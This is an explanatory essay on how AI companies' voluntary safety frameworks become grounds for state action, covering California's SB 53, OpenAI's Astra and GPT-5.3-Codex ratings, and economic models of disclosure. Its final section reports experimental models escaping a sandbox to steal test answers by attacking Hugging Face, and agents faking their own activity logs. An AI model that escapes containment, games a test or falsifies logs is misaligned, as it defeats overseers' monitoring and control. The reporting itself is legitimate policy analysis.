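# How Voluntary AI Safety Commitments Become Grounds for State Intervention

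## What AI safety frameworks promise and how a state can act on them

An AI safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests for and manages severe risks from its most capable models. Such a model might help a novice make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer systems, or automate AI research. Companies began to write these policies in 2023, when no law required them to. California and New York have since passed laws that require the largest developers to publish one, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for much the same. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes a global convergence on these frameworks.

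A voluntary statement becomes a hook when a state or a court later uses it as a ground for coercive action. Coercive action here means any measure that a company cannot lawfully refuse, such as a fine, an injunction, a licence requirement or an access ban.

### One commitment, step by step

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place". The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of ability that the company itself sets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI publicly applied such a commitment to a new model called Astra.

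OpenAI's framework has two main levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

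On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after early tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and kept testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a benchmark that asks a model to build attacks from known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI made a second test from 20 more recent ones, during which Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

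The "then" half of the promise now applied, so OpenAI had to guard against malicious users and against the model acting without authorisation. It trained Astra to refuse more forbidden requests. In tests with prompts designed to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of them, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and delayed parts of development and release while it built and tested these protections. It then judged them sufficient, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September. If OpenAI had judged them insufficient, the framework would have required it to hold the model back.

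OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests, chose the safeguards and decided they were good enough, although it also said it would have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. In the process, it put dated statements on the public record that its model was dangerous in a defined respect, that certain protections were necessary, and that they worked. Anyone with a legal or political reason can quote those statements later.

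Other companies promise less. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for release and some form of accountability, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. Anthropic, one of the eight, has since dropped its commitment to pause.

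Vague wording in a threshold makes a breach hard to prove. In Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of if-then commitments, gives a hypothetical numerical example in which an attacker with perhaps $50,000, six months and no deep expertise gains a better than 10% chance of building and releasing a catastrophic weapon. OpenAI's cyber threshold refers to "many" systems and "hardened" ones and leaves the company to decide what counts. Microsoft's framework defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Vague wording protects a company less once it has announced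 a danger, because a state can act on even a loosely worded announcement.

### From one company's policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first framework that September, calling it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its own in December. The UK government included the same idea, under the name "responsible capability scaling", in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a paper that lists practices for AI companies.

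The largest single push came at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where Britain and South Korea secured a common set of promises from sixteen companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI. Each agreed to publish a framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that threshold. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. Four more companies joined later.

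Twelve of those twenty have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index, lists six signatories with none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. According to the index, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covers AI on its own devices. The Seoul promise itself carried no penalty, and eight of the twenty signatories had not fully kept it when METR compiled the index.

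### Advocates who wanted their promises to become law

A voluntary code "hardens" when it becomes legally binding or becomes the benchmark for judging compliance with a law. Some people who promoted safety frameworks wanted this from the start.

People disagree sharply about whether dangerous AI capabilities are close. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky argues that a conditional promise suits both camps because it requires little beyond testing until the condition is met. Companies that try it learn which tests and safeguards are workable, and governments can then build rules from what worked. Karnofsky sketched a timetable of one to two years of voluntary policies, followed by formal standards and outside audits, then regulation once the practices had matured, perhaps two years or so later. He acknowledges that promises alone would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial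 opportunities, and concludes that the law should be stricter than the rules companies would write for themselves.

A year earlier, at the Bletchley Park summit, Anthropic's chief executive had similarly called such policies "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it" (Amodei 2023, *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). At Seoul, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the commitments helped lay a foundation for domestic regulation, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Looking back, Anthropic (2026) counted the California, New York and EU requirements among its policy's successes. Karnofsky, who had led the rewrite of that policy, recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had hoped governments with enough political will would treat voluntary practice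 as a "floor".

All of these people had a stake in the idea, and the later recollections were written after the outcome was known. The 2023 and 2024 statements are better evidence of intent because they predate the laws. They also show that Amodei did not want Anthropic's text written literally into law, and that Karnofsky thought it too early in 2024 to prescribe adherence to particular commitments. Not every signatory shared the hope for legislation. In the British government's Seoul announcement, the executives from Meta, Amazon and Microsoft praised common practices and norms but did not ask for laws. So hardening was partly intended, in that some participants wanted legislators to borrow practices that had proved workable. This does not show that anyone meant to supply evidence for lawsuits or emergency orders.

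### Five routes from promise to coercion

A statute can make a company's own safety framework enforceable. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so a developer that departs from its own framework breaks the law. OpenAI has designated a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet this requirement and keeps its older framework for practices that go beyond the legal minimum.

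A broken promise can count as deception. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), for example, lets courts enjoin unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In such a dispute, whether the company's conduct matched what it told the public matters more than how dangerous the model was.

A company's warnings and internal rules can serve as evidence of fault or danger. If Astra had caused damage after its release, a plaintiff could have used OpenAI's statement that the model could build attacks unaided to argue that the company foresaw the harm. Any safeguard that OpenAI had required and then skipped would have helped to show carelessness.

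A voluntary pledge can become the basis for a law, which also binds companies that never signed the pledge. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend that Chinese regulators make safety frameworks mandatory for frontier developers.

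Finally, executive officials who want to use emergency or national security powers to restrict a model need a reason to call it a threat. A developer gives them one when it announces that the model has reached a critical level. Courts and legislatures may have no part in the decision until after it takes effect.

These routes call for different precautions. A company can protect itself against an enforceable framework or a deception claim by keeping its promises or by promising less. Neither precaution helps much when a court treats a company's warning as evidence or an official cites it in an order, because the company may have kept every promise it made. In those cases, the company can protect itself by saying less about the danger.

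Private parties can also use some of these routes. Where the law allows it, a customer, an injured person or a campaign group can sue over a misleading statement, or use a company's warnings to prove negligence. Unlike an attorney general bringing the same claim, a private plaintiff does not act for the state. But this difference no longer matters if a judge grants an injunction, because the company must obey it whoever asked for it. Until a court rules, a private complaint shows only that someone has tried to use a company's words against it.

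### What the evidence has to answer

The first question is whether the commitment caused or enabled the coercion. It was a cause if the state would not have acted without it. It enabled the action if officials already wanted to act and used the company's words as a legal ground, evidence or a ready-made text. In a weaker case, officials quoted the company but had sufficient grounds elsewhere. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing whether the state had its own evidence, whether its interest came before the promise, and how it treated similar companies that had promised nothing. For example, SB 53 covers every large frontier developer, with or without an earlier framework, so no single company's promise brought that company under the law, even though industry practice helped shape the law's requirements.

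The other question is whether the prospect of coercion reduced candour. Candour here means disclosing risks, test results and incidents promptly and specifically, even when the facts are unflattering. A chilling effect is a fall in candour caused by fear of legal or political consequences, and it is hard to isolate because companies had other reasons to hold back. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report one such reason that Anthropic itself acknowledged. Under its old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. That incentive came from the voluntary framework and would have existed without any regulator.

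Outsiders may be unable to tell honest uncertainty from deliberate vagueness. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run. These results kept it from arguing that the risk was low, but such tests could not establish that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. A vague sentence about such a model might reflect the science, a commercial interest or a lawyer's advice. The company's stated reasons for redacting its risk reports are similarly mixed and include legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy.

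Law can also increase disclosure. The fuller frameworks that the Future of Life Institute described appeared as American and European compliance deadlines approached, though longer documents are not necessarily more candid. The EU code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which suggests that some reluctance to report was expected. The strongest evidence of a chilling effect would be a company reporting the same kind of finding later or more vaguely than before, after its legal exposure rose but while its commercial position and the quality of its tests stayed much the same.

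## Economic models of voluntary promises under the threat of regulation

Long before AI companies wrote safety frameworks, economists modeled what self-interested firms would promise or reveal when doing so might lead the state to act against them. Four of these models apply to AI companies. In one, the threat of regulation makes firms promise more, and in another it makes them reveal less. In the other two, firms disclose even damaging facts, but only under conditions that AI companies may not meet.

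### Promising enough to forestall a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models how companies can pre-empt environmental laws by cleaning up voluntarily. Firms first choose how much to clean up, and consumers then decide whether to campaign for a law. Because campaigning is costly, consumers do it only if a law would improve enough on what firms already do. Firms can therefore prevent a law by volunteering just enough to make the campaign not worth its cost. Both firms and consumers can be better off as a result, because they avoid the cost of a political fight.

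Suppose, for illustration, that a law would be worth 30 to the public and that winning it would cost them 12. If firms' voluntary measures already supply 18 of that 30, the law would add only 12, so the public has no reason to campaign. If the cost of campaigning falls to 5, firms must supply 25 to prevent a campaign. A stronger threat of regulation therefore leads firms to promise more, until pre-empting the law would cost them more than the law itself and they stop trying.

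This economic model predicts that AI companies will make a burst of safety commitments when legislation looks likely. It gives much less reason to expect candour, because a promise of safeguards reassures the public, whereas announcing that an AI system has become dangerous makes a law look more valuable. Heading off a law also benefits every company in the industry, so each would prefer the others to do the work. That could help explain the patchy compliance with the Seoul promise, though indifference would produce the same pattern.

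The model fits Amodei and Karnofsky badly, because they wanted voluntary practice to become law. It also leaves out one way pre-emption can backfire. A voluntary measure reduces what a law would add, but it can also make the law easier to pass, since legislators can copy a tested text and companies can hardly call it unworkable. In the example, if the voluntary measures worth 18 also cut the cost of campaigning from 12 to 8, campaigning for a law that adds 12 becomes worthwhile, and the measures bring about the law they were meant to prevent.

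### Revealing less to avoid a stricter target

A Soviet factory manager who beat this year's quota could expect a higher one next year. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) called the use of current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. Firms respond by holding back to avoid harder targets later, which is known as the ratchet effect.

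*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) applied the idea to a regulator and a firm. The firm carries out a project in each of two periods. Its costs depend on how efficient it is and how hard its managers work, but the regulator sees only the total cost. If the regulator learns the firm's efficiency in the first period, it will set terms in the second that leave the firm only the minimum profit it needs to carry on.

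An efficient firm therefore gains by looking slightly less efficient than it is. If it imitates a firm whose costs are higher by a small amount *d*, it loses first-period profit roughly in proportion to *d*², because it moves only slightly away from its best choice. In the second period, the regulator overestimates its costs and so leaves it a profit proportional to *d*. When *d* is small, the gain exceeds the loss. Laffont and Tirole prove that, with a continuous range of possible efficiencies, no first-period payment scheme can make every type of firm reveal its efficiency.

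The proof assumes that the regulator cannot promise to ignore what it learns. If it could, it would do best to offer the same terms in both periods, and the ratchet effect would disappear. Laffont and Tirole considered such a promise unrealistic in many settings, partly because one administration cannot bind the next. But Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) show in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that when there are only two types of firm, the planner can sometimes get firms to be honest by offering more generous terms at the start.

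An AI company can set off a ratchet by revealing that its model is dangerous, which invites tighter controls, or by showing that it can manage a demanding safeguard, which invites the state to require it. Karnofsky hoped for such a ratchet, in which governments would treat voluntary practice as a "floor." A company that does not want one can be expected to promise less than it can deliver, or to keep its more ambitious practices out of any legally enforceable document. OpenAI keeps its legally required framework separate from its older, more extensive one, which fits this prediction, although a company might do this merely for clarity.

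AI companies differ from Soviet factories in two ways that weaken the ratchet effect. First, a factory's output raised its own quota, but an AI law usually binds the whole industry. A company that reveals an affordable safeguard may even benefit if its rivals find the same safeguard more expensive. Second, AI companies sell capability, which gives them a reason to show it. Laffont and Tirole note that a manager whose future pay depends on a competitive market tries to look able, while the manager in their model may try to look less able. When OpenAI announced that Astra could break into well-defended systems, it gave officials a reason for concern and customers evidence of a powerful product. Whether a company plays down its models depends on whether officials or customers matter more to it.

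### Why silence can count against a company

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may say nothing. A sensible buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have earned more by saying "at least three". For the same reason, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. Since buyers assume the worst about whatever the seller leaves out, the seller does best to state the true number. Economists call this unravelling, because sellers lose the benefit of staying silent step by step.

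Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* and mentioned a regulated firm trying to persuade a regulator as one application. By this reasoning, a regulator who assumes the worst about every gap in an AI company's safety report could obtain full disclosure without a law requiring it.

Several of the model's assumptions fail for AI risk. In the model, the seller knows how many apples are in the box, and the buyer knows that the seller knows. An AI company may not have run the relevant test, or may have run it without learning much, as happened with Anthropic's biology tests. A company may therefore stay silent because it has no clear results to report, and outsiders may not be able to tell it from a company that is hiding bad news.

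Claims must also be easy to check, and finding out whether an AI model helps novices make a pathogen may take a long laboratory trial. Milgrom points out that the buyer must even be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". When the buyer can absorb only some of the data, Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable items. Officials who cannot weigh every test in a long safety report are in much the same position as this buyer.

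Every buyer wants more apples, so buyers all agree on which news is good. But a finding that a model can write new cyberattacks may please investors and alarm a security agency, so if a report doesn't mention such a finding, its readers have no single worst case to assume.

The most important difference for hooks is that a sceptical buyer can simply pay less, while a sceptical agency usually needs legal grounds and evidence to impose a fine or a ban. A company's silence seldom provides either, but a clear admission may provide both. Disclosure then leaves the company worse off than silence, the reverse of what happens in Grossman's market.

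Companies can word their commitments so that they remain free to decide what to disclose. Google DeepMind's framework says that, if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the company's commitments on sharing evaluation results at 50%, noting that the company could still choose what to share with government. A buyer would assume that such a clause promises only the minimum it allows. A regulator may assume the same, but cannot act on that suspicion as a buyer can.

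### When reporting costs less than being caught

Companies sometimes report their own pollution and safety violations because they expect worse treatment if an agency finds out first. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) analyse this choice in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Let *s* be the sanction for a violator whom the state catches, *p* the probability of being caught, and *r* the sanction for a violator who comes forward. A violator who cares only about expected cost will report if and only if

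*r* ≤ *p* × *s*.

If the sanction is 100 and the chance of detection is 20%, a violator who stays silent expects to pay 20, and will therefore confess if the state charges 20 or less for doing so. If the state charges exactly 20, the law deters violations as well as before, because the expected payment is the same, and the state no longer has to investigate those who have confessed. If investigators miss half of the violations they examine, the expected payment for staying silent falls to 10, and the charge for confessing has to fall to 10 as well.

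Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why people may still stay silent. The discount may be too small, as they judged it often was in practice. Violators may also underestimate the penalty or not know that they have broken a rule, and some know that they are unlikely to be caught.

These problems are worse for frontier AI. Most of the evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company, so the chance of detection may be low, and the company would report a problem only if reporting cost it very little. But the agency that offers a discount controls only its own penalty. Other agencies, private plaintiffs and the White House may all use the same report. Suppose the agency reduces its penalty to 5, but the report creates an expected cost of 30 from lawsuits and political action. Reporting then costs 35, while silence has an expected cost of 20, so the discount doesn't give the company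 a reason to report. Each additional way to use a report against the company raises the real value of *r*, the cost of reporting.

The model also concerns violations, and discovering a dangerous capability is not a violation. A company that discovers one may have followed every rule and so have no offence to confess. The state can penalise it for concealing the capability only if a law requires disclosure.

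State coercion can therefore discourage or encourage candour, depending on what it punishes. Acting against a company because of what it truthfully revealed raises *r* and makes silence more attractive. Penalising a company for hiding or obscuring what it knew, or for disclosing it late, raises *s*, while inspections and whistleblower protection raise *p*, and all of these make reporting more attractive. A safe harbour, which protects a company from liability for good-faith disclosure, lowers *r*. A single law can punish both silence and disclosure, for example by fining companies that omit a risk while letting anyone use an honest report against the company that made it.

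### A worked example

In this example, whose numbers are purely illustrative, a company is choosing how to word a capability threshold. A precise threshold brings it a benefit of 10 in trust from customers, staff and officials, and a vague one brings 6. Its model has a 0.5 chance of crossing the threshold. When the model crosses it, the state intervenes with probability 0.2 if the threshold was precise, because the company has in effect announced the danger, and 0.05 if it was vague. The company loses 100 if the state intervenes.

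| Case | Precise threshold | Vague threshold | Company chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 10 − (0.5 × 0.2 × 100) = 0 | 6 − (0.5 × 0.05 × 100) = 3.5 | Vague |
| Penalty of 4 for vagueness | 0 | 3.5 − 4 = −0.5 | Precise |
| State intervenes after a vague crossing with probability 0.15 | 0 | 6 − (0.5 × 0.15 × 100) = −1.5 | Precise |
| Safe harbour halves intervention after a precise crossing | 10 − (0.5 × 0.1 × 100) = 5 | 3.5 | Precise |

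At the start, the company gives up 4 in benefits by being vague, but it saves 7.5 in expected intervention costs. A penalty of 4 is enough to reverse its choice.

The third case raises only one of the starting numbers, the probability that the state intervenes after the company crosses a vaguely worded threshold. The company now prefers precise wording, because its choice depends on the gap between the probabilities of intervention under vague and precise wording. A company has a strong reason to keep its threshold vague if the state relies on the company's wording to decide when to act, but little reason if the state will act on its own tests and inspections regardless.

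The remedies in the table have different side effects. The penalty leaves the company with 0 instead of 3.5. The company might then publish no threshold at all if that would also leave it with 0, so a penalty for vagueness works better alongside a duty to publish, such as the one in SB 53. The safe harbour makes the company better off, but the state then intervenes half as often after a clearly reported crossing, and some of the interventions it forgoes might have prevented serious harm.

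A company can also keep the precise wording but raise the threshold. If the higher threshold cuts the chance of crossing it from 0.5 to 0.2, precision yields 10 − 4 = 6, more than any option in the table. The framework would look exact, but the public would get a later warning. A penalty for vagueness may have a similar effect on a company that does not know where the danger begins, because it would have to invent a number to avoid the fine.

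### Why even the direction of the effect is uncertain

In the worked example, the company does not choose how much to learn about its model, but in reality it decides which tests to run. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find that firms investigate their products more when they may keep quiet about bad results. A duty to disclose reveals more of what firms already know but gives them less reason to learn more, so the public can end up worse off. This remains true when firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was, mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect, because the firm no longer cares whether it reveals the risk. AI companies also test their models to improve and sell them, so a duty to disclose might reduce their testing by less than Polinsky and Shavell's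 analysis suggests.

Competition can lead a company to withhold safety findings even if no regulator exists. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence that its AI is dangerous. A public warning lets defenders protect themselves, for instance by patching software, but it also signals that the laboratory is ahead, which may lead a rival to speed up. More advanced laboratories have more to lose from this, so they withhold their findings more often. In one numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of the others. An outsider could easily mistake this silence for a chilling effect.

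Ding also shows that encouraging disclosure can make accidents more likely. If the laboratory's only reward for a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it issues one only when the protection outweighs the danger from a faster race. An outside reward, such as publicity, money or a safe harbour, can lead it to warn even when the danger is greater. In the numerical example, warnings reduce the probability of an accident by 0.020 percentage points without an outside reward and by 0.039 points with a reward of about 1.7 in the model's units. Once the reward exceeds 4.2, warnings increase the probability, because the extra racing they provoke adds more risk than the extra protection removes.

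With a reward of 3.25, adding a confidential channel for reporting to defenders cuts the chance that a public warning triggers a race from 61% to 8%, and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. This holds even though Ding assumes that a private report protects fewer people than a public one. But the model leaves out a drawback of secrecy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers outside evaluators working within AI companies, notes that withholding their findings from the public may make developers more willing to host the evaluators, but also removes public pressure to fix serious problems.

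Theory can thus show which quantities matter but not their values. It cannot give the size of a chilling effect or, in some cases, show whether a new legal threat would increase or reduce candour. In the worked example, the company uses vague wording if it expects the state to act on 5% of vague crossings, but switches to precise wording if it expects the state to act on more than 12%. States have intervened against AI companies too rarely for anyone to estimate this probability that closely, so a company's choice may rest on little more than its lawyers' guess.

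## Statutes that hold AI companies to their own frameworks

Under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework can owe the state up to $1 million per violation. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027. The European Union gets a comparable result through a voluntary code of practice.

California's SB 53 is direct evidence of voluntary commitments hardening into law, because legislators gave developers' existing frameworks as a reason for the act. In its opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they wrote that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", and that not every developer reported enough to protect the public.

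A stricter bill, SB 1047, had failed the year before. It would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting a model down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then convened a working group to find another approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0. Newsom had objected to SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, but SB 53 also covers only very large models. The more obvious difference is that SB 53 leaves companies to write most of the rules themselves.

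### What SB 53 requires

The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must have a framework, and the act's penalties apply only to them.

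Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, an online copy of the act's central section, lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluation, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. But the framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, and the law specifies no thresholds or safeguards. A developer must explain its approach to using outside evaluators, but no clause requires it to hire any, although an overview by Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes independent assessments as a required part of the framework.

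The framework required by SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A company could therefore argue that a promise about lesser harms is not enforceable under the act, even if it appears in the same document.

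Developers can rewrite their frameworks without permission, but they must review them at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The act does not settle which version binds a company between making a change and publishing it. For example, a company could drop a promised test on 1 March, release a model without it on 10 March and publish the change on 30 March. It would meet the publication deadline, but on the day of release the framework on its website would still promise the test.

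When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. For models it uses internally, it sends summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries for internal models matter because a model can be dangerous long before the public can use it.

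### How far the act protects candour

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The exemption protects a company that honestly reports an uncertain test result and later turns out to be wrong.

The good-faith exception does not cover a breach of the framework itself. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" as a separate violation. A company that sincerely misreads its own promise may therefore escape liability for saying it kept the promise but still owe a penalty for breaking it. A court could treat an honest mistake leniently, because the size of the penalty depends partly on the severity of the violation.

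The act also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Reports of critical incidents, summaries of internal risks and reports from employees are exempt from California's public records law.

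The confidentiality rules still let the state use what it receives. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Nothing in the act bars the Attorney General from citing a report in a lawsuit. Applied to Kaplow and Shavell's model, confidentiality makes reporting less harmful to the company by keeping the report from customers, rivals and the press. It does not create a safe harbour, because the officials with the most power to act against the company can still use the report.

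The act also protects employees who report violations, which makes concealment more likely to fail. A developer may not punish staff who handle critical safety risks for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. Since a developer violates the act by breaking its own framework, a safety researcher can report that it skipped a test the framework required without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

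### Why specific promises carry more legal risk

Suppose two companies each give one outside group three weeks to test a new model. The first company's framework promises "appropriate external testing". The second promises that at least two groups will have four weeks each. Only the second company has clearly broken its framework, and it has done so twice, by using too few groups and by allowing too little time. If a court counts these as separate violations, the company faces a penalty of up to $2 million. Over five such releases, the total would be up to $10 million.

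SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation, so a court might count by broken promise, by model or by day. It also gives a company no credit for promising more than its rivals. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company with more demanding promises to copy a less demanding rival's wording, or to move those promises out of the document that the act makes binding, as OpenAI has done with some of its practices.

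The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. One million dollars is 0.2% of the lowest annual revenue at which a developer counts as large, and the leading companies earn far more. An official finding that a company broke its safety rules might hurt it more than the fine, because customers, investors, other regulators and plaintiffs could cite it. Only the Attorney General can sue for the SB 53 penalty, so private plaintiffs who invoke the act must bring their claims under another law. This limits the number of lawsuits and makes enforcement depend on the priorities of one elected official.

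### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, explains the rating. A model is rated High if it removes obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. OpenAI tested for these skills with professional hacking puzzles, known flaws in web applications and simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to pass the thresholds on all three. It scored 90% on the web flaws, compared with 87% for its predecessor, which had been too inconsistent to count as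 High.

OpenAI considered success on these tests necessary but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks had no active defenders. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it gave the model that rating as a precaution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

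The protections that the framework requires for a High cybersecurity rating include safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. Misalignment means behaviour such as deceiving the developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken California law. OpenAI disputed the claim, and Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

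OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework was ambiguous on this point but said the system card had clarified the intended meaning. The company's tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, so it considered the condition unmet. It was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

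Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

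If OpenAI's reading of the framework is wrong, good faith would not excuse the breach. If the system card changed the framework instead of explaining it, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. If OpenAI's reading is right, its compliance depends on a judgement about autonomy that outsiders could not check. The public evidence does not show which of these is true. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny an investigation.

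The dispute also shows how SB 53 can discourage caution. OpenAI rated the model High before it was sure the model had crossed that threshold. If it had waited for firm evidence, the Midas Project would have had no High rating to cite, and the safeguards attached to that rating would not have come into question. A company that wants to avoid such an accusation can require more proof before it announces that a model has crossed a threshold. There is no evidence that OpenAI drew this lesson. Six months later, it paused some of its work on Astra, again acting on a danger it could not rule out.

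### What California did after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to the hacking test they were taking. About 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, took part. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, argued that models able to operate for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*). However, these were newer models, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

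An official from the state's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

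This exclusion may not cover OpenAI's test, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes it to do so. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. In late August, after the official had testified, outside investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much more like the fourth kind of incident. Someone would still have to judge whether the behaviour also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer does so first, when it decides whether to report.

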